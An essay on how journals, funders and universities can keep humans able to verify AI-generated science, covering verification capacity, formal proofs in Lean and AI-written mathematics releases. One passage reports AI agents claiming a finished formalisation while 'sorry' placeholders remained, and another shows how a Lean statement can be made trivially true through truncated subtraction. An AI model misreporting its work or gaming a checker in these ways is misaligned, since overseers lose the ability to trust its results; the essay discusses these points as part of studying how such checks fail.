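# Institutional Safeguards for Keeping Humans Able to Verify Science Done with AI

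## What it means to be able to check a scientific result

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write proofs, predict the structures of molecules, analyse data and draft whole papers faster than scientists can check the output. Journals, research funders, universities and laboratories have begun to adopt or debate safeguards, such as rules on what researchers must submit with a result, grants for repeating other people's work, and training that keeps specialists in practice. These safeguards are all meant to keep enough people able to tell whether a result is right, though it is not obvious what that ability consists of.

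On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are spread out. Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that no readable paper came with the proof. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer program check every step of an argument. According to the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), within a day dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that the theorem in it was the real Riemann hypothesis, and several independently written checking programs had accepted the proof.

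The result is correct, but nobody had read the proof. Reading the original release at one line a second would take about 4,700 hours, or more than two and a half working years. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. Rubinstein (2026) notes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the version of 22 November still rests on thirteen hypotheses that the guide does not prove. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

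### Skill, time and access

Verification capacity is the amount of checking that people can do in a field. It depends on their skill, their time, and their access to data, tools and records. The philosopher John Hardwig described nearly the same limits in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), using an example from Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch. A layman who wants to test a claim in astronomy cannot get access to an observatory, and he would not know how to use the instruments if he could. If he did manage an observation and it contradicted the textbook, he could rightly assume that he had made a mistake. An unskilled checker therefore learns very little when the result contradicts the claim, which is when the check matters.

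A field can lose any one of the three while it keeps the others. Time is the easiest to run out of. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a biology laboratory that uses AI to suggest 10,000 variants of a compound. The biologists still have the skill and equipment to test a compound. But if 1% of the suggestions reflect quirks of the training data and have no biological basis, the laboratory has a hundred bad leads and cannot identify them without running tests it has no time for.

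Even expert readers can't check a result if they lack access to the work behind it. Mo cites an evaluation by Luo and colleagues of two open-source systems that carry research from idea to manuscript. Luo and colleagues found favourable datasets picked after the fact, test data that overlapped with training data, misused metrics, and results selected after they were known. A competent referee could miss all of these problems in the finished paper. The evaluators needed the code and the logs of the full run to see them.

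Loss of skill is harder to notice, because the equipment and the budget stay in place. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 physics paper on the production of short-lived "charmed" particles at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. It had 99 authors, all experimentalists. One of them, William Bugg, told Hardwig that none of them could have made the changes to theory that the result might call for, that most theorists could not have run the experiment, and that neither group could have built the apparatus. If the people who maintain such a machine retired without successors, the photographs would still be in storage and the physicists would still have time, but nobody could take new data. Money can restore instrument time fairly quickly, but a specialist takes years to train and needs a practising specialist to learn from.

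In the Riemann case, anyone could download the files, but readers lacked the time to check them and, for some of the constructions, probably the background.

### Checking, understanding and trusting

A scientist checks a result by obtaining their own grounds for thinking it correct, and understands it when they see why it holds. Most scientists do neither for most of what they believe, and instead trust someone who has checked.

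Hardwig gave the standard analysis of that third relation. Suppose A has evidence for a claim and B has none. B may still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons, for instance because B knows that A carried out the necessary inquiry. Hardwig argues that B's belief is then rational, even if B could never perform the inquiry or follow A's argument. But B's reasons are not evidence for the claim, since the case for it is no stronger after B hears about A than before. They also depend on A's reasons. B may rely on C, who relies on A, but a sound chain has to end with someone who has the evidence.

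Chains like this link scientists to one another as well as to the public. Hardwig reports that many of the 99 authors would not have known how a given number in their own article was produced. Scientists repeat one another's experiments only when the result is important and something about it looks wrong. In Hardwig's account, either a person can know something "vicariously", without the evidence for it and perhaps without fully understanding it, or the community knows it and no single member does.

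B is relying on epistemic trust, an idea that Baghramian and Panizza's *Expertise and the Ethics of Trust* takes from a later paper of Hardwig's, published in 1991. It means trust in a person's beliefs and the reasons behind them, as distinct from trust in what the person will do. The University of Notre Dame's *Epistemic Trust* adds that such trust covers character as well as competence, because B needs A to be truthful as well as knowledgeable. Scientists can judge both indirectly. They can question a colleague, they know the colleague's record, and a colleague caught cheating loses a career. Mo points out that none of these methods works for an AI agent, meaning a system that pursues a goal through many steps on its own. An agent has no reputation to protect, nobody can sanction it, and its answers to questions may not match the process that produced the result.

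Formal proof avoids part of this problem. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, observes that the correctness of a formally verified proof no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence. Readers instead trust the checking programs, which are small and can be run by many people. Three months before Alpöge's release, Tao also asked what would follow if nobody understood a verified proof. Hardwig's second description does not quite cover that situation. In the charm experiment, somebody understood each piece of the reasoning, and the community as a whole had all of it. In late November 2026, there were parts of the Riemann argument that nobody understood. The people who ran the checkers had excellent evidence that the theorem was true, but the mathematical community still did not know why.

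Outside mathematics, science has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. If an AI agent designs, runs and writes up a biology experiment, and nobody repeats the work or keeps the logs, readers have to rely on the agent's own account.

### Reproduction, robustness and replication

Checking an experimental result can mean several different jobs, as the charm experiment shows. The physicists fired high-energy photons into a bubble chamber, a tank of liquid hydrogen in which charged particles leave visible trails. They went through more than two million photographs, measured about 300,000 events and found 47 that seemed to contain a charmed particle. Then they applied "cuts", rules for discarding events that could have another explanation. One cut removed every decay with fewer than two charged products. The team used the remaining 37 events to calculate how often such collisions produce charm.

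Reproduction means rerunning the original code on the original data to see whether the same numbers come out. Here, another group would check whether it also got 37 events and the same rate. This catches slips in the code, missing files and steps that nobody wrote down. It cannot catch a badly chosen cut, because the rerun applies the same cut.

Robustness is the extent to which a result survives reasonable changes in the analysis of the same data. The team looked for decays within one centimetre of the collision point. A second group could use eight millimetres, correct for the events this excludes, and see whether the calculated rate changes. If it changes a lot, the published figure depends partly on the cutoff.

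Replication means collecting new data to test the same claim, which here means exposing the chamber again, taking new photographs and making a new count. It also requires deciding beforehand what will count as agreement. With 37 events, chance alone shifts the count by about six in either direction, so a second run that found 31 would not contradict the first. A team with a different detector would also test whether the first result came from a fault in the chamber.

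Reproduction, robustness checks and replication place very different demands on verification capacity. Reproduction mainly needs access to the original files. Robustness checks need that access and the skill to know which alternative choices are defensible. Replication can be done without the original files but takes a lot of skill, time and instruments. By Bugg's account, the charm work took about 50 person-years to build and improve the equipment and perhaps another 50 to collect the data, and one group spent about 60 more analysing a third of the data. Bugg expected a better technique to overtake the measurement within three years, so nobody had much reason to repeat it exactly.

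Writers do not use these words consistently. Mo cites a survey of about 1,500 scientists in which over 70% had failed to "reproduce" other people's experiments, but most of those failures would be called failed replications here. AI makes even plain reproduction harder than it was in 1983. Mo lists the causes: companies can change their models without notice, the same request can give different answers on different days, small changes in wording alter the output, and researchers seldom record their settings.

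### The verification gap

Mo defines the verification gap as "the distance between scientific output and our ability to verify it". Her forecast of its growth starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR tracks the length of the tasks that AI agents complete with 50% reliability. That length had doubled every seven months, and every four months in 2024 and 2025. Five years hold 60 months, which gives somewhat more than eight doublings at the slower pace and fifteen at the faster:

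$$2^{8} = 256 \qquad 2^{15} = 32{,}768$$

Hence her range of roughly 250 to 30,000 times within five years.

That figure holds only if the doublings continue for all five years. Mo allows for a slowdown and says the asymmetry would remain stark, which seems fair, since one doubling a year would still give a factor of 32. The calculation also uses task length as a measure of scientific output, which is a weak assumption. When an agent goes from finishing eight-hour tasks to finishing sixteen-hour ones, the number of claims that somebody must check does not necessarily double. The agent may deliver one result either way, or its owner may run a thousand copies and deliver far more than the trend implies. The figure is also, strictly, a ratio of output to checking capacity. If a field produces 100 results a year and can check 50, a 256-fold increase in output widens the gap between the two 511-fold.

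Another assumption is that human verification capacity stays constant. The Riemann proof is evidence against this, at least in mathematics. Rubinstein records that the original was too long for anyone to read, but five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite it as a reading edition of about 300,000 lines, less than a fiftieth of the original length. King's *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) predicts that automation will make science more reproducible, but warns that it could also automate error. Mo responds that an AI checker needs checking too, and that only human judgement can end the regress. That argument is stronger for laboratory work than for theorems. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) notes that even automation "cannot rush nature's clock", because cells take time to grow. Mo is probably right about the direction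 for the experimental sciences, but the multiplier is not a sound basis for planning.

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, observes that a scientific community can keep checking papers only while the effort of checking each one, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within its collective capacity. Writing a plausible paper used to take enough work to keep many bad ones out. AI has reduced that work much more than the work of checking. An author also works out an argument only once, while every referee and careful reader has to reconstruct it from the prose.

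A small sum, purely as an illustration, gives a sense of scale. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts at once. Suppose each needed two referees, and each referee needed 40 hours:

$$722 \times 2 \times 40 = 57{,}760 \text{ hours}$$

At 1,800 working hours a year, that is about 32 years of work for one person. Divided among 1,444 referees, it is a week each, which a large profession could manage. But refereeing is specialised. If only 200 people were competent to judge these papers, each would have to spend about seven weeks, usually unpaid, on one release by one company. The 40 hours are a guess. A formal proof that a machine can check would greatly reduce the time needed to check correctness, but would save less of the time needed to understand the result.

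### Three kinds of safeguard

The safeguards that people have adopted or proposed fall into three groups, according to the part of verification capacity on which they mainly act.

Rules about what researchers must submit mainly affect access. Some require explanations that a person can follow, disclosure of how the authors used AI, or a result's provenance, which is the recorded history of the data, tools, models and people behind it. This group also includes registered reports, in which a journal reviews the question and methods before anyone knows the results, and rules that keep machine-generated database entries separate from those a person has examined. Mo wants conferences to require standard statements of what AI contributed, and notes that no major journal requires authors to submit the logs of their agents. Ma proposes that authors submit a "blueprint" with the paper, a map of its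 claims, evidence and assumptions and the links between them. A rule requiring this would improve access and also save time, because the author does extra work once and every later checker has less to do.

Checking a scientific result takes time and instruments. Funders can pay independent teams to replicate findings, or pay for bench space and staff. Google DeepMind, which builds research agents and so has a stake in the results, urges governments to open public laboratories to researchers who need to test computational predictions, and to invest in automated laboratories. It cites the $100 million that the US National Science Foundation has put into a network of these.

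The remaining measures keep people skilled. One is to give students periods of work without AI, which Google DeepMind also suggests for graduate training in science. Another is an expert reserve, a group of specialists whom an institution pays to stay in practice at work that machines normally do.

Journals, funders and university departments can each do little alone. A journal can require complete agent logs, but these may run to thousands of pages that no referee has time to read. A replication grant is of little use if nobody in the field can still run the experiment. Training takes the longest of the three to help, because a department that starts teaching a neglected technique this year will have independent checkers only when those students finish.

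## The argument for keeping people able to check, and its critics

Training specialists, repeating experiments and reading agents' logs all cost money that a university or funder could spend on new results. The case for spending it on checking has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems produce results with errors that matter.
2. Other machines miss some of these errors, because they share flaws with the system that made the result or because they test the wrong statement.
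3. People lose the skill of checking when they stop using it, and take years to rebuild it.
4. No single laboratory or journal gains enough from that skill to pay for keeping it.
5. Universities, funders and governments should therefore pay for it.

Critics have attacked every step, some of them with good evidence.

### AI results contain errors that matter

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after posting them because of one sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

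The errors also tend to fall where they are hard to spot. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, gave four AI systems ten research problems whose solutions nobody had published, and asked 30 specialists to referee the 39 answers. On seven of the ten problems, at least one answer passed. But the referees often found that a system worked through the routine steps in great detail and gave too little detail on the hardest one. Some answers appealed to "standard arguments" for that step, and some cited papers that did not contain the claimed result.

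Critics reply that people make mistakes too, and that nobody ever checked everything. Their best example is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which are mathematical descriptions of symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at about 15,000 pages, spread over more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Group theorists announced the proof complete in 1983, but needed another 1,221 pages in 2004 to fill a gap.

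In October 2026 Axiom, an AI company, released a formalisation of the whole proof, a translation that a proof checker can read. Dozens of AI agents wrote its 43.1 million lines in 24 days. The project exposed a fault in the published argument for a key step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true even though that proof was wrong.

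This example supports both sides. Machines found a mistake that experts had missed for 40 years. But the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), reports that the Axiom team fixed it with two veteran group theorists, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, using a theory Solomon had developed in 1976. The agents may manage alone next time, but in this case the field still had people who knew the old theory.

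### Other machines leave some errors uncaught

An easy way to check one AI model's work is to ask other models. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026), a mathematician in Paris, describes giving a promising argument to two or three other models and asking them what is wrong with it. Idrissi finds that their objections save time, but does not treat their agreement as confirmation, because the models' errors are not independent.

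Suppose 50 of 1,000 results are wrong and each AI model reviewing them misses one error in ten. If the models err independently, an average of five errors get past one reviewer, 0.5 get past two, and 0.05 get past three. If the models miss the same errors because they share a blind spot, five errors get past all three, and the extra reviews only make people more confident.

A machine-checkable certificate, such as a Lean proof, avoids that problem because the checking program applies fixed rules. But the certificate covers only the statement as typed. Kevin Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the typed statement is false. That slip is fairly harmless because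 nobody can prove a false statement, but a slip that made the statement too easy to prove would be worse.

Of the 290 papers in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code does not state the main theorem. In one, on a conjecture open since 1960, the code proves a corollary instead. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered these theorems, but a hurried reader could take "comes with Lean code" to mean "proved". GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports a similar gap in OpenAI's work on four-dimensional spheres. The checked proof covers one counterexample, which is enough to refute the four-dimensional conjecture, while the accompanying papers state that there are infinitely many.

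A machine-checked proof of the right theorem may still leave the written proof unchecked. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) wrote a flawed proof of the true statement that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. Their proof factorised the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is $-1$ at $x = 0$, where the polynomial is $1$. When they asked ChatGPT to translate this proof into Lean, it returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors. A user who saw the code compile might conclude that the original argument was correct.

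The critics' stronger claim is that machines will soon check better than people do, and in some cases already have. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. The number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after it went online, several people had reported problems in it that they found using AI models. Formal checking is also getting easier. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) links to instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own papers.

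Idrissi accepts that practice should change if reliable evidence shows machines making fewer mistakes than people, but asks how anyone would know the machines were still reliable once people stopped checking. A model may behave differently after an update or on a new subject, so audits need to continue, though they can be quite small. If specialists check 300 results drawn at random and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the results are wrong, even if there are a million. They need a fresh sample whenever the model or the subject changes, and they must still be able to recognise an error. Better machines therefore reduce the number of human checkers a field needs, perhaps by a lot, but not to zero.

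### Skill fades and is slow to rebuild

Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) are enthusiastic about AI in science, and some of them build AI research agents. But in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* they worry that scientists who hand over the difficult thinking will lose the ability to do it. They cite recent economic work on "knowledge collapse", in which AI weakens each person's incentive to acquire expertise until society lacks the knowledge it needs for deeper progress. Measured losses of skill in other professions give this worry some support.

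The best-known reply comes from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind. He was answering a declaration by 25 Fields medallists that calls solving problems only a "tool and proxy" for understanding (quoted in Goedecke, *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, 2026). In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that the standard for a valid proof has always changed. Geometric construction gave way to symbolic calculation, followed by numerical algorithms, computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully digested, so he sees building on verified machine proofs as an extension of an old habit. He also calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury", because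 people use many things without understanding them. Finding longitude, for example, once took enormous intellectual effort, but GPS now does it for anyone, and he argues that nobody mourns the lost skill.

Nguyen seems right about correctness. Mathematicians know how a proof checker works even when they can't follow the proof, so Lean is a reasonable next step in the sequence.

The comparison with longitude is weaker. A sailor can test a GPS reading against a lighthouse without knowing how the receiver works, and engineers who do know keep the satellites running. A surprising claim about how a cell works has no comparable check. Nguyen also expects that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what AI systems produce, and thinks this could be healthy. But someone has to train those mathematicians, so this arrangement depends on the skill that, under the premise, will fade.

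### Nobody gains enough from keeping it

The mathematician David Bessis, who had already left academia to found a company, announced a theorem on the last slide of a talk and never wrote out the proof, hoping that a younger mathematician would do it. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) now thinks that the announcement "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up", because the credit had already been taken. AI companies can now announce hundreds of theorems in the same way.

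Yet many people check results without a grant. Axiom paid for the classification, Anthropic staff wrote a shorter version of the Riemann proof, and volunteers compiled the original within a day. This is a serious objection, but all of these were famous results. Nothing prevented anyone from running the basic tests on the Lean files in OpenAI's release, but five weeks later Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet done so systematically for many of them.

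M. Levent Doğan adds in Proofs and Prompts, an essay published beside Nguyen's, that universities and journals spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they produced. On that view, universities and journals created the problem, not the firms, and they are the ones that can change what they reward.

### Why checking is often easier than finding

Paying people to check results makes most sense if checking takes much less work than discovery. It often does, because a search may go through millions of candidates while a check looks at one. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers's point that someone looking for a counterexample can keep guessing until one object works, but a proof has to cover every case.

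Factorisation has the largest gap. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that

$$2^{67} - 1 = 193{,}707{,}721 \times 761{,}838{,}257{,}287$$

Finding the smaller factor by dividing by each prime in turn would take more than ten million divisions. Checking the answer takes one long multiplication with 108 single-digit products, which a patient schoolchild can do without knowing Cole's method.

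Whether a long proof is quicker to check than to produce depends on who checks it. Alpöge worked with Claude for months on the Riemann hypothesis. In a run that Rubinstein finished on 26 November, six checking programs accepted the shortened version after five hours. A human reader would need far longer than the months it took to produce. Torres notes that Alpöge put the written versions at more than 250,000 pages, which would take more than 50 years to read at 20 pages a day for 250 days a year. Short proofs are also slow to check. The First Proof referees met for two days to grade answers of at most 12 pages, so if all 30 worked throughout, each answer took about a day and a half of expert time.

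A drug prediction takes much longer to check than to make. A model can propose a compound in minutes, and a laboratory can test fairly quickly whether it binds to its target, but finding out whether it helps patients requires a clinical trial. To distinguish a 55% recovery rate from a 50% one at the usual statistical thresholds, a trial needs roughly 1,560 people in each group, and reading the model's output more carefully does not shorten the trial.

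Climate models are the hardest case because a forecast for 2100 cannot be tested directly before then. Scientists run the models over past decades, compare the results with observations and other models, and look for violations of physical laws such as the conservation of energy. But two models that match twentieth-century observations equally well can give different forecasts for this century, and the historical record is not an independent test of a model trained on it. Checking therefore depends on people who know which processes matter and where the data are sparse, so losing those skills would do the most damage here.

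### The cost of delay

Critics object to this conclusion because checking takes time, and delays can cause deaths. If a drug would save 12,000 people a year, each month of delay for an extra check would lead to 1,000 deaths.

That calculation assumes that everyone waits for the check. A second laboratory can repeat an early experiment while the next trial goes ahead, and mathematicians can use a certified theorem while others work out why it holds. dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, concedes that understanding limits how fast a person can do mathematics, but thinks the work could still go much faster with a human in the loop. When a check must come first, as with proof that a drug is safe, the calculation should also count the patients a bad drug would harm.

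Haste has other drawbacks. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but warn that doing it badly would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage.

### Three goals

People who argue about these premises often want different things from checking. Some want errors caught and don't mind who or what catches them, so the natural safeguards for them are certificates, automated tests, replication and small random audits. If machines turn out to be better at catching errors, this goal favours giving them most of the work.

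Others want people to keep understanding scientific results. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, point out that a readable proof gives a reason for belief that does not rest on anyone's word, since a reader can in principle check it alone. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes results verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied them himself. This goal requires readable explanations, training and paid specialists, and it matters just as much when checking machines improve. Its value is harder to put a price on, though, and a health ministry might fairly agree with Nguyen about luxuries.

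A further goal is independence from the firms that own the models. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory. The code compiled only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Nothing suggests that the check was unsound, but it depended on help from the company being checked.

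Public computing and open models address this. The Leiden Declaration, a set of principles for AI in mathematics, asks governments to invest in public alternatives to commercial technology and institutions to support researchers who would be in a weak position against a large firm (Universiteit Leiden, 2026). Jimenez and colleagues want funders to pay for independent reimplementations, partly because groups that all query the same models may converge on the same methods.

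The goals can also conflict. Rubinstein ran the Riemann checks on the University of Waterloo's own servers, which made the checks more independent. But he wrote the human guide with Claude, Codex and Gemini, so he relied on three companies for help explaining a proof that one of them had produced.

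## Proofs people can follow and proofs only a machine can check

Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof and the checking programs he ran meet different standards of proof. The programs confirmed the whole argument without explaining it. A reader of the guide can follow much of the argument but has to take thirteen hypotheses on trust. People have argued about whether a computer's confirmation is enough since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem.

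The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Appel and Haken showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. A computer then ran for about 1,200 hours to show that no such map could contain any of them.

### Surveyable proofs

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was a proof in the traditional sense. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a competent person can read it through, follow it and judge it as a whole. Nobody could do that with the computer's part. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians believed the theorem partly on experimental grounds, because they trusted that the machine and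 the program had worked, much as a physicist trusts a detector.

Tymoczko compared appealing to a computer in a proof to an imaginary case on Mars. Simon is a mathematical genius whose early proofs everyone can follow. Later he announces theorems and says only that he has verified them and that the proofs are too long to print. His colleagues start writing "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought the two appeals had the same form, except that people have better grounds for trusting the computer.

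Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied in 1980 that surveyability matters to how people check proofs but is not part of what makes something a proof. On that view, a long proof is no less a proof if some other method checks it equally well. That addresses the worry about correctness but does not help people who want to understand the theorem.

It is also sometimes unclear whether a proof is surveyable. Specialists could read any one of the articles that make up the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, but probably very few people, if any, have read all of them.

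### Referees who could not finish

In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that equal balls cannot be packed more densely than in the pyramids grocers make with oranges, which fill about 74% of the space. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof he had built with his student Samuel Ferguson. It consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to a panel of twelve referees. After about four years, the head of the panel, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain it was right but could not certify all the computer calculations. An editor told Hales that the referees had "run out of energy to devote to the problem". The journal published the written part in 2005 anyway.

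By then Hales had started Flyspeck, a project to translate the entire proof, including the calculations, into a form that software could check. His team finished in 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) says the work took about 20 person-years and 500,000 lines. Few mathematicians would put that much work into a theorem that nearly everyone already believed. Formalisation has since become much faster. Hales notes that Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days.

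### How a proof assistant works

Flyspeck used proof assistants, programs in which a person or an AI writes mathematics in a language exact enough for a computer to check. The idea goes back about a century to David Hilbert, who defined a proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, as B follows from "A" and "A implies B". Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, knows of no mathematician who ever submitted an article written strictly that way. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013, makes such proofs practical because software fills in most of the small steps.

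Here is a complete Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = k + k

theorem even_add (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) :=
  match hm, hn with
  | ⟨k, hk⟩, ⟨l, hl⟩ => ⟨k + l, by omega⟩
```

The first line defines a number n as even if there is some k with n = k + k. The next two lines are the statement, and the last two are the proof.

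In Lean, a statement describes what would count as evidence for it, and a proof is an object that fits the description. Evidence that m is even consists of a number k and a proof that m = k + k. The proof above takes such a pair for m and another, with a number l, for n. It returns the number k + l and a proof that m + n = (k + l) + (k + l). `omega` calls a search program that proves this equation.

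The proof term is the finished proof with every step written out. Lean passes it to the kernel, a small program that applies fixed rules to decide whether the term proves the statement. Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe this design in *Lean*, their MIT lecture notes, as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. Nobody needs to trust `omega`, or the AI model that wrote a proof, because the kernel checks every term by the same rules.

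Lean can also list the axioms a theorem depends on. Most proofs need no axioms beyond the three named in Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, a page on a personal website. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as one. `Classical.choice` picks out an object once a proof has shown that one exists.

An extra entry called `sorryAx` means that the author left a gap and filled it with `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean allows so that people can work on unfinished proofs. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) describes AI agents that reported a finished formalisation while placeholders remained. It proposes rerunning every check in an environment that the agents cannot reach.

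### What a passed check guarantees

When the kernel accepts a proof, the typed statement follows from the listed axioms under the definitions in the files, provided the kernel and the computer worked properly. This is a stronger assurance than any referee can give, but a human still needs to check the typed statement. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) argues that reviewing and testing such statements matters more now that AI writes the proofs.

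Theorems that use subtraction are easy to misread. Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a Lean function has to return a value for every input. No natural number equals 2 − 3, so Lean's library sets the answer to 0. Someone could therefore prove in Lean that income minus costs is never below zero, for all natural numbers, and describe the theorem in English as "no company ever makes a loss". But a company with an income of 2 and costs of 3 has lost 1, even though Lean's answer is 0.

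Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built a more serious version. The Goldbach conjecture, still open when Karazoupis wrote, proposes that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis wrote a Lean statement that, for every even N from 6 upwards, there are two primes whose sum minus N is 0. The primes 3 and 3 always work, because Lean's subtraction on natural numbers gives 0 whenever the result would be negative, so 6 − 20 is 0. Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, since the statement as written is true. When Karazoupis tested 999,998 values of N with ordinary integers, the pair gave the correct sum only for N = 6.

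Anyone who knows Lean would spot that trick in a one-line statement, but some statements rest on many definitions. One Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond the standard library, according to Buzzard's post on Xena. The statement of Axiom's classification theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked its definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom had proved it.

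Better software can reduce this work but can't finish it. For a machine to check that a formal statement matches an informal question, somebody must first write the question formally, and then somebody must check that version against the informal one. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) calls this the grounding regress, and it stops only when a person judges that the formal version means the same thing as the informal one.

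Loose descriptions may be common. The owner of Artificial Wasteland put 26 Lean files from the site through checks like these. All six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. This is only one small site, checked by its owner, though the owner had no reason to exaggerate the failures.

Bastounis and colleagues produced this mismatch with a polynomial, and it also turned up in a published result. They found that the text and the Lean proof OpenAI released about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, do not correspond.

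### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI claimed full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, selected from about 4,000 that its model had tried. According to Friedman's essay in Proofs and Prompts, the model spent an average of three hours on each result, and each paper lists only "OpenAI" as its author.

Reports differ on how much of the release came with Lean code, mainly because they count different things. Buzzard's "around 45%" is the share of the 722 papers with any Lean code, or about 325 papers. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026), gives about 42%, which is the share of main results with Lean material. DeMillo and Lipton's *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) reports 162 machine-verified papers. That would be 22% of the papers but 44% of the 372 problems, so 162 may be the number of problems.

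None of these figures is the share of papers whose main theorem has a certificate. Excluding the 38 or so theorems whose code does not state the main result leaves about 252 of Buzzard's 290. If each of those belongs to a different paper, that is 35% of the release.

The three papers that OpenAI withdrew had no Lean code. 新智元 traces the sign error to one paper, where a quantity should have been −1 under the paper's convention but the model used +1. After the correction, a count that had to be zero for the argument to work was no longer zero, so the theorem the argument relied on did not apply. OpenAI revised fourteen other papers on the day of the withdrawals.

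A kernel would have rejected a calculation with the wrong sign, so the withdrawals support formalising more of the release. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, suggested that OpenAI should have published the Lean-verified manuscripts first and posted the rest separately with a request for help.

### The case against machine proof

DeMillo and Lipton draw the opposite lesson. They have held this view since at least 1979, when they and Alan Perlis published *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, an attack on plans to prove computer programs correct by machine. They argued that a theorem becomes reliable when mathematicians read it, explain it to one another, find other proofs and use it in their own work, because this exposes errors. A machine-checked proof about a program never goes through this process, because it is thousands of lines of tedious detail that nobody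 will read.

This argument depended on readers being the best way to find errors. The Kepler proof is a counterexample, since twelve willing readers gave up on checking it and software completed the check. The 1979 paper made a stronger case that the step from an informal requirement to a formal one must itself be informal, which is another instance of the grounding regress.

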